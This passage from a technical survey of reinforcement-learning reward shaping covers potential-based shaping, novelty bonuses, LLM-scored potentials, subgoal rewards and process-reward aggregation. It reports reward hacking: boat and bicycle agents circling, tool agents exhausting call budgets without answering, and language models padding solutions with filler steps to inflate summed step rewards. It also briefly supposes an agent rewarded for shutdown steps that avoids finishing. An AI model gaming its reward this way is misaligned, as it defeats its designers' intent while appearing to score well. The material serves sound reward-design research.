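$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\text{advice}}(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a'),$$

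and moving the terms around gives $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = R^{\text{advice}}(s,a)$. The shaping reward has the potential-based form and also equals the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy would not change if Φ started at zero, because the correction would then be zero too.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this is wrong. The action values are off by the current potential $\Phi_t$, not its starting value $\Phi_0$, so starting at zero corrects only the first step. The problem is easier to see once Φ has settled, because the agent is then training on the terminal reward plus the advice. If the advice is a fixed bonus for each search, the agent receives that same bonus on top of the terminal reward.

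Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and bad advice that paid 1 for each move away from it. In results averaged over 50 runs, the agent failed to settle on the best policy, and more exploration did not help. When they added the right correction, $\Phi_t$, the agent found the best policy despite the bad advice. With the same correction, however, good advice made the agent learn more slowly than no advice. They attribute this to $\Phi$ growing more negative for the recommended actions during training. The agent corrects with the newest value, but its earlier shaping rewards came from older, less negative values, so the correction overshoots and discourages the good actions.

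Their remedy, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its action values $Q$ from the original reward only. It learns Φ from the advice separately, and when it acts greedily it chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a).$$

The minus sign undoes the reversed sign of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0. The advice therefore influences the agent most early on, when the agent knows little, and not at all once ξ reaches 0. With good advice, PIES learned faster than the plain agent on a 20-by-20 grid and at balancing a pole on a cart. With bad advice, it still found the best policy on the small grid.

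These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Behboudian and colleagues chose the speed of the fade to suit the advice. On the small grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance. The guarantee also applies only after the fade, and only if the agent can still correct its action values by then.

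### Making novelty bonuses safe

Designers often give agents intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states or encountering something the agent failed to predict. These rewards help agents explore but rarely have the potential-based form. Bahrpeyma reviews several attempts since 2024 to keep the exploration benefit without changing the best policy.

Two of them, by Forbes and colleagues in 2024, make the agent pay the bonuses back. In the more general version, called generalized reward matching, the agent receives at step $t$

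$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is the bonus from step $i$ and $m_{t,i}$ is the share of it that the agent returns at step $t$. For each bonus the shares must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and none may fall due before the agent has earned the bonus. The factor $\gamma^{i-t}$ makes up for discounting. At γ = 0.9, an agent that earned 0.1 for a search and returns it two steps later has to return 0.1/0.81, or about 0.123. If the search agent had to do this for every search, policy B would gain nothing from its ten bonuses. In simple grid tasks, uncorrected novelty bonuses led agents to worse policies.

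Cancelling the entire bonus can also remove its benefit. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which agents seldom find any reward by chance, these corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. A third method from Forbes and colleagues (2025), action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), retained the benefit there. It uses the agent's value estimates to check whether the bonus would make an inferior action look as good as the best one, and changes the bonus if it would. Inferior actions may otherwise receive any bonus. However, the guarantee depends on the value estimates and on training settling into a stable policy.

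Lidayan and colleagues (2025) define the potential on everything the agent has seen so far, so that it can reward the agent for gaining knowledge. If that potential is bounded and only rises during training, the policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal. A bounded quantity can't keep rising by noticeable amounts, so the shaping rewards lose their influence on the agent's behavior.

### Language-model scores as potentials

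A language model can estimate an agent's progress from a description of the current state, so its score is a natural candidate for a potential. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) build on this idea in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. In their system, one language model splits a task into subgoals and rates progress on the current subgoal from 0 to 1, while a smaller network trained with PPO chooses the actions. They claim that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy.

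They checked this by calculation on a task with three states and γ = 0.9, in which going forward twice gives a reward of 1 and each wait gives −0.1. The best policy stayed the best under four different potentials, including one with scores 10 to 20 times as large as the reward. But the check seems to have missed the condition that the final state's potential must be zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy's value fell from 0.9 to 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is the final state's potential discounted over two steps. With a potential of −3 everywhere, the same calculation would give 1.47 for finishing and 2.0 for waiting at the start forever, so finishing would no longer be the best policy. Progress scores are never negative, but the claim covers any bounded potential.

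A more practical problem arises when the subgoal changes, because the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$ uses the same subgoal $g$ in both terms. When the agent completes a subgoal, the arrival step adds the score for the finished subgoal, but the next step subtracts the score for the new one. If these scores are 1 and 0.1, the agent keeps 0.9, ignoring discounting. This is an ordinary subgoal bonus again, and the bonuses from a plan of several subgoals could add up to more than the task reward. The published proof treats the sum as telescoping and omits this remainder. Using the new subgoal $g'$ in the arrival term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$, fixes the problem.

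The training results also don't show whether such scores help, because Hounwanou and colleagues switched the shaping off for these runs. It needed about two language-model calls per step, and they were working without a graphics processor. On a small grid task with a key and a locked door, the system succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and plain PPO in 28.1%, with three runs each and wide, overlapping error ranges. The system's agent never advanced past its first subgoal, because the program that checked for completion did not recognise the planner's wording.

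A model's score for the same state can also vary from one call to the next. If a program requests the score twice and gets 0.6 and then 0.4, the two terms don't cancel. Storing the first score and using it both times solves this. Process reward models can also supply potentials if the agent's reward is the change in score from one step to the next, which is the idea behind the Delta method in "Adding up step scores".

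### Learning speed and normalization

The theorem describes which policies are best, but not how soon an agent will find one. Suppose the designer of the search agent sets the potential after nine searches to 0.9 by mistake. An agent that keeps searching collects 0.7 in shaping rewards and loses 0.9 when the episode ends. Until its value function predicts that loss, searching looks better than answering. The best policy is still A, but the agent may need many more rollouts to find it.

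Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that Q-learning with a table of action values makes the same updates with shaping as it would without shaping if the table started at the potential Φ instead of zero. The agent also makes the same choices, as long as it chooses by comparing the values within each state. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of future returns, which the agent later corrects through experience.

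With neural networks, the equivalence is no longer exact. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to every potential could noticeably improve learning in deep networks, although in theory it should make no difference. One plausible reason is that the constant changes the reward of every step when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, adding 10 to the potential lowers each step's reward by 0.1. A network whose initial predictions are near zero then overestimates every state at first, which can encourage the agent to try new actions.

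In GRPO, the guarantee can make shaping useless. If the algorithm uses whole-rollout totals with γ = 1, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from every rollout for a prompt, because they all start in the same state. Subtracting the group mean removes that constant and leaves the advantages unchanged, so a group of 16 failures still provides no learning signal. Crediting each turn with the rewards that follow it does not add much. The turn's return becomes the terminal reward minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts only as a baseline, which can reduce noise but on average does not favour one action over another. Shaping helps more when a method such as PPO uses predicted values in place of distant rewards, because an action that raises the potential can then earn credit almost immediately.

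Normalizing the individual step rewards can destroy the cancellation altogether. Suppose a designer normalized the search agent's shaping rewards the way *DeepSeekMath* normalized step scores, in a group with equal numbers of three-turn A rollouts and ten-turn B rollouts. Before normalization, each rollout's shaping rewards total −0.2. The mean step reward is about −0.03, so subtracting it adds about 0.03 per turn, which raises B's total more because B has seven more turns. After division by the standard deviation, A's shaping total is −0.37 and B's is +0.37.

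## When a subgoal pays better than the goal

The search agent keeps its bonus whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. With γ = 1, policy A earns $2b + 0.8$ on average, policy C earns $9b + 0.3$ and policy B earns $10b$.

| Bonus $b$ | A | C | B | Best-paid policy | Correct answers under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | A | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 2.10 | 2.00 | C | 30% |
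| 0.4 | 1.60 | 3.90 | 4.00 | B | 0% |

A earns more reward than C only when $7b < 0.5$, or $b$ is below about 0.071. C then earns the most until $b$ reaches 0.3, and above 0.3 the agent earns the most by never answering.

An extra search raises the agent's expected reward when the bonus for it exceeds the resulting drop in expected terminal reward. C's seven extra searches lower the chance of a correct answer by 0.5, or about 0.071 each, so with a terminal reward of 1, any bonus above 0.071 per search favors making them. A bonus of that size adds only 0.14 to the reward for a good rollout. If the agent could also stop at three searches, and the third lowered its chance of success only from 0.80 to 0.79, a bonus of 0.02 would be enough to favor the third search.

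The safe range also shrinks as the task gets longer. With a limit of 100 turns, suppose the agent could search 99 times and still answer correctly 30% of the time. A would then earn the higher return only while $97b < 0.5$, or $b$ below about 0.005. The upper threshold would remain at 0.3, because it depends only on the last turn, when the agent can either answer for an average reward of 0.3 or search again for $b$. Discounting also changes only the lower threshold, which rises to about 0.126 at γ = 0.9 because A collects its terminal reward earlier.

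Policy B repeats a rewarded step and avoids finishing. An agent can have either of these faults without the other. It can also fail without either, by doing each part of the task in the way that is best for that part alone.

### Collecting the same reward again

The oldest well-known case is the bicycle agent mentioned earlier. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained it to keep a bicycle upright and ride to a goal. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, it learned to circle the goal at varying distances without ever reaching it. Each loop returned it to where it began, so it could earn the same reward again.

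OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the other standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent was supposed to finish the race as fast as possible, but it was rewarded for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward was not potential-based and changed the optimal policy to circling. A better learning algorithm would therefore have made the boat circle more reliably.

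Both cases show that an agent can keep collecting a subgoal's reward only if that reward becomes available again. A cyclist can lose distance and regain it, the boat could hit the same targets again, and a search agent can always run another query.

### Putting off the end

Some rewards tempt an agent to keep the episode going, whatever it does in the meantime. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, demonstrated this with a small version of Pac-Man. The agent received +10 for eating all the food and −10 if the ghost caught it. They added various smaller rewards and measured how often the agent won after a given number of training episodes:

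| Added reward | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per food pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per food pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for eating food helped a great deal early on. Rewarding survival badly hurt its performance. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, left the food, and eventually got caught anyway. Eating the last pellet ends the game and stops the survival rewards, and before discounting, surviving ten more steps earns as much as winning. The win rate was still rising when the experiment stopped, so the results show that the survival reward made learning much worse, but not whether it also made winning less rewarding than continuing to play.

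Language-model agents that use tools do something similar when their reward has no term for stopping. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions by calling programs such as molar-mass calculators. Each question needs two to six calls, 3.15 on average, and comes with a reference list of the correct calls. In one experiment the only reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. After 100 steps of GRPO, with no supervised training beforehand, the agent averaged 18.33 calls per question. Half of those calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of episodes it exhausted its budget without answering.

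(The average of 18.33 is odd, since the stated budget is 16 calls. The reported precision and recall imply about 15.7 scored calls per question, so the safest reading is that the agent called tools for as long as it could.)

Dariani and colleagues then replaced recall with F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the agent's calls that are on the reference list. They scored each version by whether it called the right tools, in percent:

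| | Untrained model | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.2 | 98.3 | 90.0 |
| Precision | 85.1 | 19.7 | 94.3 |
| F1 | 85.6 | 32.8 | 92.1 |

The recall reward raised recall but left the agent performing far worse than it did without training. The untrained model answered 54% of the questions correctly, whereas the recall-trained one answered at most about 3% of them, correctly or not. With the three versions of the F1 reward, the agent made 3.06 to 3.16 calls per question and always finished.

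The incentive here differs from the one in the boat example. Recall counts each reference call once, so repeating a call brought the agent neither reward nor penalty. Another call might be on the list, while stopping to answer brought no reward, so the agent had no reason to finish. Capping the bonus would not have helped, since recall is already capped at 1.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, made a similar comparison and also tested the opposite error. Their agents had up to 32 turns to complete tasks made up of several sub-questions with known answers. If a task has $n$ sub-questions and the agent solves $\hat n$ of them with $c$ tool calls, recall is $\hat n/n$ and precision is $\hat n/c$. The researchers kept the starting model, data and algorithm fixed and trained with recall alone, precision alone or F1 as the reward.

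With recall alone, the number of turns rose sharply and the rollouts grew longer until training collapsed (see "How conflict makes training unstable"). With precision alone, the agent made fewer and fewer calls and became brittle on multi-step tasks, and training also collapsed, though later. Training was stable only with F1.

The formulas explain both failures. For these definitions F1 simplifies to

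$$F_1 = \frac{2\hat n}{n + c}.$$

Another call raises this score, on average, if its chance of solving a new sub-question is more than half the current score. Suppose an agent has solved three of four sub-questions in three calls. Its score is 6/7, so a fourth call raises the expected score if its chance of success is above about 43%. Under recall, a call can never lower the score, so the agent can keep making calls however unlikely they are to succeed. Under precision, an agent that solves one sub-question with its first call already has the maximum score of 1. Further calls can't raise that score but may lower it, so the agent does best to stop with three of the four sub-questions unsolved.

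F1 removes the incentive to keep going, but it still rewards subgoals. In the chemistry experiments it never depended on the final answer, and there is weak evidence that this matters. Dariani and colleagues trained another model, Llama-3.1-8B, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning using the F1 reward. The second stage raised tool F1 from 94.8 to 95.9, while correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64%. That drop is 11 questions out of 200, which could be chance, and on two other models the share of correct answers rose by about three points.

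Including the final answer in the reward did not help either, because the checking program required every number that a tool had returned to appear verbatim in the answer. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, so this part of the reward was largely noise.

### Good parts, poor whole

An agent that cannot collect any reward twice and always finishes the task can still do badly if it learns each part separately.

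An agent starts in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal in the next room, losing 1 for every step. The near door is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the goal. The far door is 6 steps from the agent and 4 from the goal. The designer splits the task into two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal", and trains a policy for each on its own reward. The first policy learns to take the near door because it is the quickest way out. The second learns the shortest path to the goal from wherever it starts. Each policy is optimal for its own reward, but together they take 15 steps, while the route through the far door takes 10.

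Thomas Dietterich named the two standards in 2000, in his work on MAXQ, a method that splits a task into a hierarchy of subtasks. A solution is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it relies on. It is hierarchically optimal if no other solution that fits the same hierarchy earns more reward on the whole task. The 15-step trip is recursively optimal and the 10-step trip is hierarchically optimal. Recursive optimality is useful in practice because a policy for leaving rooms does not depend on why the agent is leaving, so the agent can reuse it elsewhere.

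A larger terminal reward would not fix the two-door agent, because the policy for leaving the room never receives any of it. In the search example, by contrast, a small enough bonus or a large enough reward for answering restores policy A.

A language-model agent could have the same problem if its search turns were rewarded only for whether the answer appeared somewhere in the results. Fetching very long pages would raise this reward by making the answer more likely to appear, but the model might then be unable to find the answer in its context.

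In the two-door room, the designer can fix the problem by adding the value of each exit, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on, to the exit policy's reward. This adds −12 at the near door and −4 at the far one, bringing the totals to −15 and −10, so the policy picks the far door. The fix works because the agent leaves the room only once. If the agent could stay in a valuable place and receive that place's value again at every step, the fix would cause the same problem.

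### Treating a means as an end

Marklund and colleagues analyse this error. People often reward a state because good things tend to follow from it, even if nothing good happens there. Marklund and colleagues used a small model to show that, in some environments, even a slight error undermines the natural defence of this practice, which is that it merely encourages the agent to work as a person would, through states that people consider promising.

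The model has three states: a common state with reward 0, a subgoal with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward, $M$. An agent in the common state that tries to reach the subgoal succeeds at each step with a small probability ε. Once at the subgoal, it can stay or move to the goal at each step. From the goal it returns to the common state. The process never ends, and the agent maximises its average reward per step.

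Take $M = 100$ and ε = 0.01. A full round then lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer rewards the subgoal with 5 instead of −1 because the agent has to pass through it. A full round now earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the subgoal earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there for good, and under the true reward it gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average in this environment.

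Even 5 is more than it takes. Staying pays better as soon as the subgoal's reward exceeds

$$\frac{\varepsilon M}{1+\varepsilon},$$

which is 0.99 here, or about 1% of the reward for the goal.

To say what a slight error is, Marklund and colleagues describe the designer's reward $\hat r$ as a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the value $V_*$ of each state under the best policy:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

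(They also allow rescaling and adding a constant, neither of which changes which policy is best.) β is the degree of conflation. Their main theorem is that for any fixed β above zero, the agent will stay at the subgoal forever if $M$ is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example with $M = 100$, a β of about 0.02 is enough.

An error that is slight relative to the goal can still outweigh the other rewards and penalties the agent receives at each step. The subgoal's value in that example is about 97 higher than the common state's, so 2% of it is nearly 2, enough to turn a penalty of 1 into a reward of about 1. A designer who thinks of a bonus as a modest percentage of the terminal reward will make an error of this kind.

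The result depends on two properties of the environment. The agent can visit the highly rewarded state only rarely, and it can occupy a state with high value but low reward without limit. If either property is missing, the error has to be much larger to produce the same result. With ε = 1, for example, the agent leaves the common state at once, a round takes three steps, and the subgoal's reward would have to exceed half of $M$ before staying there earned more than continuing to the goal.

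Tasks for language-model agents nearly always have the first property, since reaching the goal ends the episode and so cannot be repeated. Whether they have the second depends on whether the agent can repeat the rewarded step, and for how long. Marklund and colleagues assume an endless process, but a real agent has a turn limit, which caps how much it can gain by staying at the subgoal. In the search example, the error had to reach 7% to cause a problem with ten turns, but only half a percent with a hundred. The warning about slight errors therefore applies mainly to long tasks.

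Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only their three-state environment, and they expect few real rewards to be an exact mixture of the kind the definition requires. For evidence outside the model, they cite Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding and seldom jumped up to catch him. In a recording of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learned reward rises as the agent climbs, which fits the explanation, but nobody seems to have measured how much these learned rewards mixed value with reward.

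The other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn to have a patient repeatedly resist the compulsion for a minute, because curing the patient would end the visits and the rewards. An agent that earns rewards for steps toward shutting itself down would have a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

### How value gets into a learned reward

Such a bonus can arise even if the designer doesn't add it by hand. Developers often learn a reward from human choices. A person compares two short stretches of behaviour, and the training program fits a reward function that gives the preferred stretch the higher total. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the flaw in this method with a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure in the corner. People prefer the path that gets closer to the treasure, even when both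 paths stop short of it and have earned the same reward. The program can represent their expectation of future reward only as reward for the path itself, so it gives reward for being close.

Marklund and colleagues prove how complete the confusion can be. Suppose people compare single steps and choose by the reward of the step plus the value of the state it leads to. If the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the standard method learns a reward equal to the value function plus a constant. In the three-state model, the agent then stays at the subgoal for every ε between 0 and 1, so long as

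$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

At ε = 0.01, that only requires $M$ to be greater than about 1.01. When people compare longer stretches, the method learns a blend of reward and value, which can still mislead the agent. Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 to correct this by modeling the choices as they were made. The program then learns a reward function and a value function together, and the value function can capture people's expectations about what comes next.

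In principle, the advantage of each action under the best policy would be a safe reward. Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that an agent trained on it keeps the same best policies. This is expected, since the advantage equals the average shaped reward under the ideal potential described earlier. In the three-state model, staying at the subgoal would bring a penalty at every step. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in several environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The best action's advantage is zero, so a small overestimate makes its learned reward positive, and the agent can then collect that reward repeatedly.

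The distinction matters for process reward models. A model trained on how often sampled continuations reach the right answer estimates value. The section "Adding up step scores" explains what happens when a training program sums these scores as if they were rewards.

### Subgoals the agent can reach only once

Subgoal rewards can still help an agent learn to reach the goal. Rewarding food in Pac-Man raised the win rate after 500 episodes from 0.1% to 33%. A food pellet is what Zhai and colleagues call a one-way subgoal, because the agent cannot eat the same pellet twice. Their analysis shows when such subgoals speed up learning and what drawbacks they can have.

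They measure speed with value iteration, an algorithm that starts with every state's value at zero and then recalculates all the values in repeated sweeps, each time using the best state next to each one. A reward's influence spreads one step per sweep. If only the goal has a reward, an agent at the start needs as many sweeps to find its way as there are steps from start to goal. If every route passes through the same one-way subgoals in the same order, and each has a reward, the agent needs only as many sweeps as the longest gap between consecutive rewarded states. In their example, this cuts the number of sweeps from 8 to 3, and the agent still takes the shortest path.

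Experiments with ordinary Q-learning showed a similar gain. In a small maze with a single path, after 36 training episodes, the agent reached the exit in all of 100 trials if it received +1 at marked squares on the way, and in 10 of 100 if only the exit was rewarded. In a maze with three routes, each behind locked doors, after 40 episodes it reached the exit in 90 of 100 trials with the intermediate rewards and in 3 of 100 without them.

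Subgoal rewards can lead an agent to take a longer route when routes have different subgoals. In another maze, the shortest route took 12 steps, and a 24-step route had more keys to pick up and doors to open. The agent received +2 for each key and each door. When the reward for reaching the exit was 10, the agent learned the 24-step route and kept to it through 3,150 episodes. When the exit reward was 1,000, the agent also took long routes at first, averaging about 23 steps after 150 episodes, but the average fell to 12.2 by the end.

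The discount factor of 0.9 accounts for the difference. A reward of 10 is worth about 3.1 if it arrives at step 12 and 0.9 at step 24, so the longer route loses 2.2, and a few extra keys and doors can make up for that if they come early enough. With a reward of 1,000, the loss is about 225, more than all the keys in the maze could make up for. Both agents reached the exit in every trial by then. Whether the detour counts as a failure depends on the final objective. If the designer only wants the agent to get out, the extra rewards do no harm.

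Without the one-way property, the guarantee no longer holds. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which the agent can re-enter a subgoal worth 100 at every step, while the goal is worth 10, so the agent never leaves the subgoal. At γ = 0.9 and with the goal one move away, delaying the goal by one step reduces its discounted value by 1, so any subgoal reward above 1 would have the same effect.

One recommendation is to keep rewards small for subgoals that the agent can revisit. The rewards used to train a system to play the video game *Dota 2* are an example. Winning was worth 5. Destroying a tower was worth between 2.25 and 4.5, and destroying a barracks was worth 6, more than winning, but the agent can destroy a given building only once. Gaining gold, which the agent does throughout the game, was worth 0.006.

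The theory assumes that actions have deterministic results, that all subgoals have equal rewards, and that the agent can reach the goal from every state. A language-model agent may not satisfy these assumptions. The last one rules out dead ends, where collecting a subgoal makes the goal unreachable, but an agent may reach a dead end if it fills its context with material to collect a subgoal.

Still, the idea carries over to the search agent. Suppose the designer gives the bonus only for the first two searches. A then earns $2b + 0.8$, C earns $2b + 0.3$ and B earns $2b$, so A is ahead for every value of $b$. The agent may still take a detour, however. On an easy question that the model could answer correctly 85% of the time without searching, a bonus above 0.025 would make it search twice first, lowering its accuracy to 80%.

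Many useful subgoals can be reached only once, or are easy to define that way, such as the first time a particular test passes or a search finds the answer. A reward for each step of reasoning is harder to limit this way, because the model can always write another step.

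## Adding up step scores: sum, average, minimum and difference

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and the training program converts these scores into a reward. Even if every score is sensible, the reward can favour bad solutions, depending on the formula.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in three steps, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. In another attempt it makes a mistake in the second step, adds eight easy steps that restate what it already has, and gives a wrong answer. The steps in this attempt score 0.9, 0.4 and then 0.98 eight times.

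| Rule | Short, correct | Padded, wrong | What raises the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 9.14 | More steps of any kind |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.91 | Easy steps that dilute a weak one |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.4 | A better worst step, or fewer risky steps |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0.9 | A better first step |

Under the difference rule, each step's reward is its own score minus the next step's, and the last step's reward is its full score. These rewards add up to the first step's score, so padding doesn't raise the total. But the mistake doesn't lower it either, so the terminal reward has to distinguish the two solutions. If each step's reward is instead its score minus the previous step's, the total is the last step's score, and the padded solution gets the higher total, 0.98 to 0.9.

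The mean does not reward length itself. With three filler steps, the wrong solution would average 0.85 and rank below the correct one, but with four or more it ranks higher. The minimum ranks the two solutions correctly, but extra steps can never raise it, so a reply of just "Thank you" would rank above both if the PRM scored it 0.95.

If a correct answer earned a terminal reward of 1, the short solution would win under the mean, 1.87 to 0.91, but still lose under the sum, 3.6 to 9.14. When step scores lie between 0 and 1, the mean, minimum and difference keep the intermediate total in that range however long the solution is, while the sum grows until the model reaches its length limit.

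### Why accurate scores still reward padding

Even with a more accurate PRM, summing step scores would reward filler steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained their PRM on labels from sampled continuations, counting a step as correct if any of eight continuations reached the right answer. A filler step usually leaves the answer as reachable as before, so it counts as correct by this standard, and an accurate PRM would give it a high score.

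When step scores estimate the chance of success, summing them treats value as reward, the confusion described in the previous section. If the chance of success stays at 0.9 through ten steps, the scores sum to 9, because each step gets credit for the same prospects again. The model can exploit this by writing more steps until it reaches its length limit.

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train the language model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned its PRM score. With the success reward alone, the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fell further after that.

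The solutions had become longer, with many more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later wrote steps that contained a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave some of these only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score increases the sum, and this sample's return came to 146.42.

When the model received a single learned score for the whole solution, at the end, accuracy was again 30.6%. The damage therefore seems to have come from adding up many scores rather than from using a learned model.

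### Testing a rule on damaged solutions

This flaw can be found without training anything. Gao and colleagues took a correct solution and damaged it in three ways: they added nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeated a step in the middle, or repeated the last sentence. They then compared each damaged version's return with the original's. None of these changes improves the solution, so a higher return for a damaged version means the rule favours padding.

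The plain sum gave much higher returns to the versions with nonsense steps and repeated steps, and two common remedies did not fix this. With a penalty for each step, padding still raised the return in all three tests. Taking the mean of the step scores instead of the sum still gave a higher return for repeating the last sentence, once there were enough copies.

Gao and colleagues proposed two other rules. The first, Clip, picks a threshold η and replaces each score $r_k$ with

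$$\min(r_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

A step above the threshold gets zero reward and a step below it gets a negative reward, so padding can no longer raise the total. With η = 0.9, the short solution in the invented example gets −0.1 and the padded one gets −0.5. The model could still avoid negative rewards by leaving out difficult steps, so the success reward has to make those steps worthwhile.

The other rule, Delta, uses differences. In a solution with $K$ steps, step $k$ earns

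$$
\begin{cases}
r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1,\\
r_k & \text{if } k = K-1,\\
0 & \text{if } k = K.
\end{cases}
$$

The last step gets no process reward because the success reward already covers it. The process rewards from any earlier step onward telescope to that step's score, so the full sum is the first step's score, $r_1$. Each step therefore gets credit for its score once, and later steps cannot add to it.

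Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts in the opposite direction and does not have the same guarantee. The total still contains $r_1$, so a model can gain by opening with a step that the PRM scores highly. Delta also gives the model a small incentive to put off answering, because an answer gets credit only for success, while another step gets the same credit plus its own score. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because a clipped score is never positive.

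On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the results were as follows:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Success only | 30.6% |
| Success and summed scores | 11.2% (after one epoch) |
| Success and normalized scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Success and Clip | 30.3% |
| Success and Delta | 30.7% |
| Success, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Training with Delta alone stayed stable, so the incentive to delay did no visible harm. Normalizing the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only postponed the decline.

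Clip and Delta prevented the damage, but the step scores then helped only a little. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both methods to add the step scores to the success reward changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points. When the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely next token, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points.

### Letting the worst step decide

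Developers also use PRMs after training, to choose the best of many finished solutions, and they often rank each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, carried this rule over to training in a method called PURE. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$
G_t =
\begin{cases}
\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\
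0 & \text{if } t > w.
\end{cases}
$$

Each step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, because those steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing, because they cannot change the minimum. A step's value is the average of this return over the ways the solution might continue.

In practice, PURE leaves the usual summing code in place and changes the scores beforehand:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

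Lower scores get larger weights, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the lowest score. At $T = 0.1$, the setting in the main experiments, the invented solutions above would get totals of 0.84 and 0.42, close to their minimums of 0.8 and 0.4.

(Cheng and colleagues also compared temperatures. Average accuracy was 45.6% at 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. But the scores for 0.1 match, benchmark by benchmark, those that the main results give for a run without verified answers, so one set may be a copying error.)

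Their PRM can give negative scores, which changes how summation goes wrong. In one wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number, the model wrote three planning steps and then six solving steps, some of them incorrect. With summation and no baselines, the planning steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solving steps had negative advantages, so the update would make the model plan more and solve less. With PURE, all nine advantages were negative, and the first incorrect step received the largest penalty.

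The main experiments used about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summation, training on a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before any training. The runs with PURE lasted much longer:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verified answers only | 48.3% |
| PURE, no verified answers | 49.3% |
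| PURE, verified answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

PURE also needed only about 30% as many steps as training on verified answers to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark, MATH-500.

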